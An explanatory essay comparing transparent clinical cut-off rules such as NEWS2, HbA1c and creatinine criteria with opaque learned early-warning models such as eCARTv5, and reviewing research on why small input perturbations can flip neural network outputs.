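# Why opaque learned systems need guardrails: small input changes, large output changes, and the comparison with clinical thresholds

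## What separates a rule with a cut-off from a learned model?

Hospitals use early warning scores to find patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse. Some of these scores are rules with a cut-off, which people write explicitly and which change their answer when a measured value crosses a stated number. Others come from learned models, which are functions from inputs to outputs whose parameters a training program has fitted to data, in this case the records of past patients. A hospital can use both kinds of score for the same patient.

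Suppose a 70-year-old woman is two days out from an operation. A nurse counts 22 breaths a minute and records an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a systolic blood pressure of 108 mmHg, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 37.4°C. The patient is awake and coherent. Under the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), the standard score for adults in English NHS hospitals, these readings add up to 5 points, which calls for an urgent review. The same readings also go to eCARTv5, a learned model that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2024 for detecting deterioration. The software combines them with the patient's age, blood results and readings over the past day, and returns a number between 0 and 100. A score of 93 or above counts as moderate risk. The nurse can check the NEWS2 score by hand, but not the eCARTv5 score.

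### How NEWS2 reaches its total

The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body, published this scoring in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a revision of its 2012 score. Staff make seven observations and give each one 0 to 3 points according to the band its value falls in, generally more the further the value is from normal.

| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
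|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation, usual scale (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Oxygen saturation, second scale (%) | 88–92; 93 or more on air | 86–87; 93–94 on oxygen | 84–85; 95–96 on oxygen | 83 or less; 97 or more on oxygen |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | – | oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
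| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or fewer; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, responsive only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Only one of the two oxygen scales applies to each patient. The second is for people, mostly with chronic lung disease, whose doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92%. The woman in the example gets 2 points for her breathing and 1 each for saturation, blood pressure and pulse.

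The total runs from 0 to 20. Ward staff themselves manage patients with a total of 0 to 4. At 5 or 6, a clinician trained in acute illness reviews the patient urgently, and nurses repeat the observations at least every hour. At 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills carries out an emergency assessment, and monitoring becomes continuous. A score of 3 on any single observation also triggers an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, even if the total is low.

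### How a learned model reaches its score

Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, describe medical learned models as software of which other software, the training procedure, generates large parts from data. Logistic regression is the simplest case to follow. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability:

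p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The x's are the inputs (pulse, age and so on) and the w's are the weights. People choose the form of the equation, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the outcomes in past records as closely as it can. With only a handful of inputs, a person can see from the fitted equation whether each one raises or lowers the probability.

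eCARTv5 has a less readable form, which Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, call a gradient-boosted machine. Its building block is the decision tree, a branching series of comparisons. One branch might run: breathing rate above 23, then systolic pressure below 104, then a particular blood result above some value. At the end of each branch stands a number. Training starts from a constant guess, builds a small tree that reduces the error of that guess, adds it, builds another tree on the error that remains, and so on. The model's output is the sum over all the trees, turned into a probability. Nobody writes the 23 or the 104 (both invented here). The program tries many possible cuts and keeps those that most reduce the error on the training data.

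The training data for eCARTv5 came from 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois. The developers divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and trained the model to predict, from the patient's record at the start of a block, whether the patient would die or move to intensive care before the block ended. They then scaled the output to run from 0 to 100. When Churpek and colleagues applied the model to past admissions at other hospitals, patients deteriorated within 24 hours in 9.0% of the cases that scored 93 or more, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration.

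The developers also apply cut-offs to this score, reporting results at 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk, alongside 5 and 7 for the original NEWS. Both systems therefore have published cut-offs, but they differ in how they calculate the score.

### What comes before the cut

NEWS2 takes seven inputs, while eCARTv5, a learned model, takes 97, which is already too many to calculate a score by hand. How each system combines its inputs matters more than how many it takes.

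People chose the boundaries in NEWS2 and can explain why. According to the Royal College of Physicians, its working group reviewed the weightings in other scores, adjusted them based on its members' clinical opinion, and tested the result on nearly 200,000 sets of observations from one hospital. People also used data to revise the rules. A single score of 3 once carried the same weight as a total of 5, but the 2017 revision downgraded it after an analysis found that escalating care on that basis would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. In eCARTv5, people chose the candidate inputs, the outcome to predict and the final thresholds, while the training program set the thousands of smaller boundaries in between solely to reduce error.

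A person can also list every boundary in NEWS2. The usual oxygen scale gives 22 of them, which divide the input space (the set of all inputs the system could receive) into 12,000 combinations of bands, each with a known total and few enough to fit in a spreadsheet. The bands do not interact, so a pulse of 95 earns 1 point whatever the breathing rate. In eCARTv5's trees, a cut on the pulse may apply only after two or three other comparisons, and the next tree may cut the pulse at a different value. Someone with the model file could print every comparison, but the list would not show which sets of readings produce a score of 93. Even a single cut on each of the 97 inputs would give 2⁹⁷ combinations, about 1.6 × 10²⁹.

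A learned model can be opaque in the sense that a person cannot follow the path from input to output even with all the parameters in view. Secrecy is a separate problem. The 2021 study *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reported that Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital record software, had not made public the structure, parameters or training of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score it sells. Publishing these details would end the secrecy, but publication would do little for a model that people still could not follow.

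A person can work out a NEWS2 score from the table in a minute, even for readings that no one has seen before. A pulse of 250, for example, scores 3 points, the same as a pulse of 131. Finding an eCARTv5 score requires running the program, and each run gives the score for only one set of readings.

People can work out the answer from NEWS2 in advance, which is useful but less important than whether the answer is right. The score can mislead in patients with spinal cord injury, for example, because their pulse, temperature and blood pressure fluctuate for other reasons.

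### Why hospitals want the learned model anyway

The short list of inputs has drawbacks. NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out, and it produces many false alarms.

Researchers usually compare such scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System, counting a death on the ward or a direct transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as deterioration. eCARTv5 had an AUROC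 of 0.895, NEWS2 0.831 and the original NEWS 0.829.

The practical gain is easier to see in the number of alerts. Edelson and colleagues set the cut-off for eCARTv5 at 94, where it detected about the same share of deteriorations as a NEWS of 5. Over the whole period, NEWS would have raised an alert in 115,301 stays and eCARTv5 in 73,761. Of the 16,693 stays in which the patient deteriorated, NEWS would have flagged 14,055 and eCARTv5 13,989. Using eCARTv5 instead of NEWS would therefore have meant alerts in about 41,500 fewer stays and 66 more missed cases, which is a very good trade if the result holds elsewhere.

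These results call for some caution, partly because Edelson, Churpek and Carey had all helped to develop eCARTv5. Their larger study, on 1.77 million past admissions, found lower values for both scores but a similar gap (0.834 against 0.766), which persisted when the software ran on live hospital data. Training on data also does not guarantee an advantage. In the Yale comparison, the Epic index reached only 0.808, lower than the result for a score that a nurse can add up by hand.

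*Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a much wider gap, using models trained on 174,393 emergency admissions to Salford Royal Hospital in England. The best model, which used the free-text notes staff write when a patient arrives, reached an average precision of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for NEWS. Average precision rewards a model for catching cases with few false alarms. A random ranking would score about 0.05 here, the share of patients who had a critical event. I would not take the gap at face value, because the study is retrospective, covers one hospital, and includes the patient's main diagnosis among the inputs. If staff settled some of those diagnoses after admission, the model used information that was not available when the patient arrived.

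### Robust to what?

All these figures measure performance on the inputs as staff recorded them. Two models with the same AUROC could behave quite differently if one reading had been slightly higher or lower.

A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves the patient's clinical state unchanged. Ordinary perturbations arise in normal use, such as when one nurse counts 22 breaths and another would have counted 21, a photograph of a mole is rotated, or someone types 59 instead of 95. They can persist, as in eCARTv5, where the most important input is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, so a single overcount may stay in the calculation for a day. An adversarial perturbation is one that someone has searched for because it changes the model's output.

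Robustness is how little a model's output changes under a stated set of perturbations. One measure is the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes. A model that gave every patient a score of 10 would have a flip rate of zero, but it would be worthless. A model also needs responsiveness, meaning that its output changes when the patient's condition does. These two requirements can conflict when the same input change has more than one possible cause. A pulse that goes from 95 to 112 may reflect a loose sensor or the start of a bleed, and a model that receives only the pulse cannot distinguish the two.

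The words "a stated set" in that definition carry a lot of weight, because researchers call models robust for very different reasons. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, examined 274 records and found eight concepts under the one word:

- input perturbations and alterations, such as noise, blur or rotation
- missing data
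- label noise, for instance when the training data record the treatment a patient received in place of the diagnosis
- imbalanced data, where the outcome of interest is rare
- feature extraction and selection, such as image measurements that shift with the contrast of an ultrasound scan
- model specification and learning, meaning the choices developers make in training
- external data and domain shift, such as a new hospital, scanner or age group
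- adversarial attacks

Several of these concepts concern how developers build a model and have little to do with what happens to one patient's readings afterwards. Researchers have also studied some much more than others. Balendran and colleagues broke the records down into 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and concept, of which 27% involved input perturbations and 3% imbalanced data. Adversarial attacks came up only for deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Other models may also be vulnerable, since this finding reflects only what researchers have studied.

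eCARTv5 itself shows why the object matters. Its developers tested it at 21 hospitals outside the training set, and it kept most of its accuracy. That is good evidence of robustness to external data. It leaves open how far the score moves for one patient when one reading is slightly off.

If a model may not be robust, a hospital can add guardrails, which are checks outside the model. An input guardrail accepts, corrects or rejects an input before the model uses it. eCARTv5 has a simple one that treats physiologically impossible values as entry errors and passes them on as missing. It would stop a pulse of 950, but not a 95 mistyped as 59, because 59 is a plausible pulse. An output guardrail limits, blocks or refers an output before anyone acts on it. Rules have guardrails too. The Royal College of Physicians excludes children under 16 and pregnant women from NEWS2, and tells staff who think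 a total score overstates a patient's illness to refer the decision to a senior colleague.

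## What does a small change do to a rule with a cut-off?

A small change in input can also cause a large change in the output of a rule with a cut-off. In NEWS2, a patient who takes 20 breaths a minute scores 0 for breathing, and one who takes 21 scores 2. The woman in the example took 22 breaths a minute and had a total of 5. A nurse who counted for 30 seconds and doubled the result could have recorded 20 by missing one breath, and the total would then have been 3. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a patient with a total of 5 needs an urgent review, whereas a patient with a total of 3 needs new observations every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more.

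### How far one reading can move NEWS2

Anyone with the scoring chart can work out a limit on these jumps. The total is a sum of seven scores:

T = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇, where each s is 0, 1, 2 or 3

In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), each of the seven readings adds at most 3 points to the total, and the points for one reading do not depend on the others. If one reading changes and the other six stay the same, the total therefore changes by at most 3. Two wrong readings can change it by at most 6.

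The rows are independent except on the second oxygen scale, where the points for a saturation of 93% or more depend on whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. A patient with a saturation of 97% on air scores 0 for both saturation and air. If someone wrongly records that the patient is on oxygen, those scores become 3 and 2, and the total rises by 5. At 95% or 96%, the same error raises the total by 4. So one wrong entry can change the total by at most 3 on the usual oxygen scale, but by more on the second.

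Most jumps are smaller. Of the 22 boundaries on the usual scale, fifteen change the score by 1 point and five change it by 2. The only two that change it by 3 are the step from a systolic pressure of 219 to 220 and the step from alert to any other state of consciousness.

One error can change the total by only a limited amount, but it can still change the response a lot, because the response has cut-offs of its own. For a patient with a total of 4, one extra point brings an urgent review and three extra points bring the emergency team. The limit does rule out some changes, so on the usual scale one wrong reading cannot raise a patient's total from 3 to the emergency level of 7. eCARTv5 has no chart from which a nurse could work out how much a miscounted breathing rate might change the score.

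### How often noise crosses a cut-off

The chance of a wrong answer depends on how close the patient is to the cut-off and how noisy the measurement is. Diagnosing diabetes with the HbA1c blood test is a convenient example because the rule has one input and one cut-off. The test measures the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, that has sugar attached, which reflects blood sugar over the past two or three months. A result of 6.5% or more counts as diabetes.

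Suppose that the total measurement error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. This is an assumed figure, and the example ignores rounding. The chance that a test reads as diabetic is then

P = 1 − Φ((6.5 − true value) / 0.15)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A true value of 6.4% lies 0.67 standard deviations below the cut-off, which gives a chance of about 25%. A true value of 6.0% lies 3.33 standard deviations below it, and the chance drops to about 0.04%.

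| True HbA1c | One test reads 6.5% or more | Two independent tests both do |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 0.04% | less than 0.001% |
| 6.2% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 6.4% | 25% | 6% |
| 6.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 6.6% | 75% | 56% |
| 6.8% | 98% | 96% |

Requiring two positive tests before a diagnosis adds a guardrail to the rule without changing the cut-off. For someone with a true value of 6.4%, it reduces the chance of a false diagnosis from 25% to about 6%.

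It also raises the chance of a missed diagnosis from 25% to 44% for someone with a true value of 6.6%, who does have diabetes by this definition. Averaging the two results gives about a 17% chance of a wrong answer at both 6.4% and 6.6%. Which procedure is better depends on whether a false diagnosis or a missed one does more harm.

A clinic can repeat only the positive tests that fall near the cut-off. If it repeats results between 6.5% and 6.8% and accepts anything higher at once, a person with a true value of 6.4% still has only about a 7% chance of a false diagnosis. Almost everyone whose true value is well above the cut-off avoids a second blood test.

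All of this assumes the two errors are independent. If the laboratory's machine reads 0.2 points too high all week, a patient whose true value is 6.4% will test as diabetic 75% of the time on one test and 56% of the time on both of two tests. Repeating a test on the same machine gives little protection against an error in the machine.

### Cut-offs on a change

Some rules apply a cut-off to the difference between two measurements, so noise in either one can affect the result. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, largely from rises in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. *Optimization of Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) Time Definitions* describes the international criteria, under which a patient qualifies for the diagnosis if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reaches at least 1.5 times its baseline within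 seven days. Low urine output also qualifies.

If a patient's kidney function is stable and each reading varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 5%, the chance of a false rise depends on the patient's creatinine level. At a true creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.07, and noise produces a rise of 0.3 in about one in 90,000 pairs. At 2.0 mg/dL, which suggests already poor kidney function, the standard deviation doubles to 0.14 and the chance becomes 1.7%. With four readings within 48 hours, there are six pairs, and the chance that at least one shows a rise of 0.3 rises to about 8%. The criterion of 1.5 times baseline avoids this problem because the rise it requires grows with the patient's usual level.

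A cut-off at a small rise in creatinine lets doctors detect acute kidney injury earlier, but laboratory error and normal biological variation also produce small rises. In *False-Positive Rate of AKI Using Consensus Creatinine–Based Criteria*, Lin, Fernandez and colleagues (2015) examined creatinine measurements from a group of patients and simulated the false diagnoses that this noise would cause. Simulation suits the question because researchers can set the true creatinine value, which they cannot know for a real patient. According to Medical Xpress (2015), they concluded that patients without the condition may meet the definition, and that the quality and frequency of laboratory tests both contribute to these false positives.

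The result of any such simulation depends on how much noise is added, and 5% may be too little. According to *24-hour Serum Creatinine Variation Associates with Short- and Long-Term All-Cause Mortality*, research on healthy people has found that creatinine changes within a day by up to almost 30% on average, and food accounts for most of this fluctuation. At 1.0 mg/dL, a 30% change is 0.3 mg/dL, which is equal to the cut-off. The same paper calls the cut-offs arbitrary, because too little is known about how creatinine varies within a day in people with different levels of kidney function.

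### Newborns on either side of 1,500 grams

False labels matter because people act on them. The best-known attempt to measure the consequences is a study of newborns. A baby under 1,500 g has a "very low birth weight", and hospitals use that label, in formal protocols or as a rule of thumb, to decide how intensively to treat the baby.

*Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) used this cut-off to estimate the effect of the extra care. Babies of 1,490 g and 1,510 g should be about equally healthy, so a sudden difference in death rates at 1,500 g would suggest that the care was responsible. The method, called regression discontinuity, fits one line to the death rates just below the cut-off and another to those just above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The data covered about 202,000 American births between 1983 and 2002 with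 recorded weights within 85 g of the cut-off. Babies just below it were 0.95 percentage points less likely to die in their first year than the slightly heavier babies just above it (standard error 0.48).

Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010) reproduced this estimate in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs* but disputed what it meant. Recorded birth weights pile up at round numbers, partly because many scales are coarse. Modern scales for newborns measure in steps of 1 to 5 g, but mechanical baby scales can have steps of up to 200 g, and some staff weigh in ounces. Compared with other babies, those with round-number weights are more likely to have mothers with little education, score lower on a standard check of health after birth, and die more often. Two of these piles lie at or just above the cut-off, at 1,500 g and 1,503 g (53 ounces), so they make the heavier side look worse whether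 or not the care has any effect.

To test this explanation, Barreca, Guldi and colleagues repeated the analysis at every multiple of 100 g from 1,000 to 3,000 g, although hospitals have no reason to change treatment at most of these weights. Nearly all the estimates showed better survival just below the line. When they narrowed the window from 85 g to 30 g, all 84 estimates did. They then excluded every baby whose weight was a multiple of 100 g or a whole number of ounces, which left 53,974 of 202,078 babies, and the effect at 1,500 g fell from 0.95 points to zero.

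Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2011), in *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, showed the same mechanism in artificial data. They generated samples of 10,000 cases in which crossing the cut-off had no effect, but a fifth of the cases sat at round numbers and had a higher average outcome. The standard method still found an effect, and the error grew as they narrowed the window around the cut-off, which researchers normally do to make the comparison fairer.

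The original team, Almond, Doyle and colleagues, replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011) that the estimates shrink but remain large without the newborns closest to the cut-off. They found the effect mainly in hospitals they classed as low-quality, where it was about the same size with or without those newborns.

The critics' conclusion that the label has no effect on deaths is too strong. Their estimate of zero has a standard error of 0.50 points, so the usual 95% interval just includes a benefit of 0.95 points. However, they note that another way of calculating the error makes it much smaller. *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson, 2013) used the same cut-off in Chile and Norway and found lower mortality and better school results among children who received the extra care. Some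 benefit seems likely, but its size in the American data is uncertain.

The dispute is mainly about deaths, and less about whether hospitals treat babies differently on the two sides of the line. That difference in treatment means a few grams can change a baby's care, and with it the records on which developers later train models. Coarse scales can also put a baby on the wrong side of the line. A scale that rounds to the nearest 100 g shows 1,500 g for a baby of 1,460 g, who then misses the label. The least precise weights are more common among poorer families, so this error affects their babies more often.

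### Why keep cut-offs?

Statisticians have long objected to splitting continuous measurements in two. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) points out that the split treats people just either side of the line as very different, though they are very similar. The split also discards information. Splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's statistical power as much as throwing away a third of its data would. In one model of survival with a liver disease, keeping bilirubin (a pigment that the liver clears) as a continuous measurement explained 31% more of the variation between patients than splitting it at the median did. Researchers who try several cut-offs and keep the one with the most striking result also tend to overestimate the difference between the groups.

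These arguments are about research, and Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help in clinical practice. A doctor eventually has to decide whether to treat, so even a continuous score needs a cut-off. Their objection applies more to cutting early, as NEWS2 does. It puts each measurement into a band before adding up the points, so a pulse of 91 counts the same as a pulse of 110. eCARTv5 makes many finer cuts and combines them before anyone applies a threshold to the score, which may partly explain why it ranks patients better. Altman and Royston also note that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups. Most rows of NEWS2 have at least four bands, so it loses less information than a single cut-off would.

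In return, hospitals get a rule that staff can use, audit and contest. The Royal College of Physicians presents NEWS as a common language. When hospitals used different scores, staff who moved between them could misunderstand each other and miss warning signs. By 2017, more than 120,000 NHS staff had completed the online NEWS training. Auditing is also simple, because anyone with the patient's chart can recalculate the total and check whether the response matched it.

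Staff can contest the rule, but the process is slow. Some told the training provider, OCB Media, that they wanted to change thresholds they found too sensitive. It replied that hospitals should decide locally how to respond to a score, but not change the scoring. Objections can succeed at the national level. The 2017 revision introduced the second oxygen scale for patients with chronic lung disease after a review of feedback and evidence from users, much of it about these patients. Staff could make that case because they could see which row of the chart gave these patients the wrong points.

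### Knowing where to measure again

Knowing the cut-offs also helps clinicians with a single patient. If they know how noisy a measurement is, they can work out in advance which results will be too close to a cut-off to trust. With the error assumed above, an HbA1c between 6.2% and 6.8% is worth repeating, but one of 5.5% or 8% is not.

The woman on the ward is exactly at the cut-off for an urgent review. A nurse can see from the chart that her total would fall to 4 if her saturation were 96% instead of 95%, her systolic pressure 111 instead of 108, or her pulse 90 instead of 95. A breathing rate of 20 would bring it down to 3. The nurse therefore knows that the decision is close, and that counting the breaths again for a full minute is a good way to check it.

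Staff can also see from an eCARTv5 score of 93 that the patient is at a cut-off, but they can't see which of the 97 inputs to measure again. A score of 60 is well below 93, but the patient may still be close to a cut-off, because a small change in one reading might move the score a long way.

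## Why can a small change move a learned model's output so far?

Much of the research on this question began with photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest changes that would make its answer wrong. They found such a change for every picture they tried. In one set of examples, changes averaging less than two of the 255 grey levels, which people can hardly see, made AlexNet classify every picture as an ostrich. Researchers have since proposed several overlapping explanations, and more than one can hold for the same model.

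### Many small effects can add up

A linear score, such as the weighted sum in logistic regression, is enough to produce the effect. This sum is called the log-odds. Take a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high. With three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.0025 or −0.0025 (invented figures). Now move each input by one grey level, or 1/255, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the sum the same way:

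change in log-odds = 150,528 × 0.0025 × 1/255 ≈ 1.48

If the probability of disease was 0.50, it is now 0.81, and nobody looking at the two images could tell them apart.

If each input instead moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the log-odds is then √150,528 × 0.0025 × 1/255, or about 0.004, and the probability stays at 0.50. The worst change is about 388 times as large as a typical random one, although both move every input by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

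Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that most increased the error. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

Random noise and worst-case changes therefore test different things. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen by a search, made it misclassify every digit. Training on random noise gives little protection against worst-case changes. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of digits with worst-case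 changes. Training on random noise left that figure between 86% and 90%, while training on worst-case changes reduced it to 17.9%.

A hospital usually wants to know how often normal measurement error will change a patient's result. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, show that the distance to the nearest input with a different answer is not a valid measure of this, because that input may lie in a direction that real errors almost never take. They instead draw many plausible errors for one case and count how often the answer changes. This method is practical only for models with few input variables.

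Some ordinary errors are systematic, though. A longer exposure, for example, makes every pixel brighter. If 60% of the weights in the example are positive, raising every pixel by one grey level moves the log-odds by 0.30 and the probability from 0.50 to 0.57. This change is far smaller than the worst case, but nearly 80 times the typical random change.

The same arithmetic produces a smaller effect in models that use patient records. eCARTv5 takes 97 inputs, and with that many, the worst change to a linear score is at most about ten times as large as a typical random change. A single weight can still be large enough for a small change in its input to move the score far.

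Instability is also a separate problem from opacity. In a linear score, each weight has a fixed effect that anyone can read, yet the model can still be very sensitive to small input changes. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one therefore does not guarantee stable answers.

This explanation is less certain for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave almost linearly because developers choose components that are easy to train. They had some evidence: when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread a digit altered to fool the deep one, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Different models also share enough of the weakness that combining them helps little. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one of its members.

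*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed a network's output along the straight line from an image to its altered version. The line crossed many linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. Near-linearity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although small effects can still add up in a nonlinear function.

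### Layers can multiply a difference

The Lipschitz constant puts a limit on how sensitive a function can be. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. If L is 3, the output never changes by more than three times the distance between the inputs.

The Lipschitz constant L depends on how people measure distance. L is only 0.97 for the linear score above if we use ordinary straight-line distance, but moving all 150,528 inputs by one grey level covers a distance of 1.52, and 0.97 × 1.52 gives the same 1.48 as before. If distance means the largest change in any single input, L is 376. Anyone who quotes a Lipschitz constant for a medical model needs to state which distance they used and whether a short distance means a small clinical difference.

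A rule with a cut-off has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its answer jumps when the input crosses the cut-off, however small the change. By this measure the diabetes rule is less stable than any neural network, but clinicians know the value at which its answer changes.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. If the layers have constants L₁ to L_K, the whole network satisfies

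L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

If each of ten layers can at most double a difference between inputs, together they could magnify it up to 1,024 times. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the limit on a network's magnification can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit for each of AlexNet's eight main layers and got values between 2.75 and 11. The product of these limits is about 790,000, leaving aside the layers that rescale the signal.

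This product is an upper bound, and the true constant may be much lower. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. But together the layers leave the size of every difference unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not prove that a network is unstable, but a small enough bound proves that no change of a given size can alter its answer. Certificates of robustness can use such bounds.

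The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still treats the product of layer constants as a standard bound. The bound shows how a deep network could be very sensitive, but it doesn't explain why training makes it so, or why a change that fools one network often fools another.

### Fragile features can be useful

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation for why a small change can fool a model and why the same change can fool another. Models are trained for accuracy, so they learn to rely on any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns people cannot see. Some of these patterns are real, but a small change to the input can disturb them. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so the same change can fool both.

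Their definitions make this precise. Let y be the true label, +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

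As a made-up example, suppose the shape of a tumour has an average agreement of 1.0 with the diagnosis, and small changes to the image can reduce this only to 0.8. The feature is therefore robust. A faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.3, which small changes can reduce to −0.2, so that it points to the wrong diagnosis. A model trained in the ordinary way learns to use both features, because both improve accuracy on unaltered images.

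Ilyas and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training picture very slightly so that an existing network put it in another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the small changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

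| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last result is the lowest but the most informative. When every dog has the label "cat", the network learns the wrong answer from a dog's visible features, so its success on ordinary pictures must come from the small changes.

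### Objections to the fragile-features account

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the small changes might also contain faint traces of robust features. He found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy when the labels were chosen at random. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that this can happen with random labels, but noted that with fixed wrong labels, the robust features work against the correct answer. The 43.7% figure from fixed wrong labels is therefore safer to rely on than the 63.3% from random labels.

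In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other small changes contain no useful features. He searched for changes that would fool one network without affecting the answers of ten similar networks. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes from the standard search. Networks trained on pictures altered this way did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from fragile features. They argued that fixing a model's quirks will not be enough while it also depends on real patterns that are easy to disturb.

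Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether fragile features are useful outside the kind of training that produced them. On a set of small photographs, networks trained with labels on fragile features alone reached 65% of the accuracy of networks trained on the original pictures. For a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures, the figure was 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one method of training. But they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured that method. Even if the shortcuts work only in training with labels, they still matter in medicine, where developers often use diagnoses and outcomes as labels.

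Fragile features may still be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, developers could not simply remove them as noise, because some would be part of the evidence a doctor uses.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) treat fragile features and model-specific quirks as separate causes of large output changes and measure how much each contributes. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting points. If a small change to a picture also moved the copies' outputs, the researchers took this as a sign that it had altered a feature of the data. If their outputs hardly moved, the change had probably exploited a quirk of the original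 network.

Both causes turned up, and their shares depended on the size of the change. When each pixel changed by up to 3 grey levels, the copies hardly reacted to about 40% of the successful changes. This share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8. Quirks therefore account for many of the smallest successful changes, while larger ones mostly act on fragile features.

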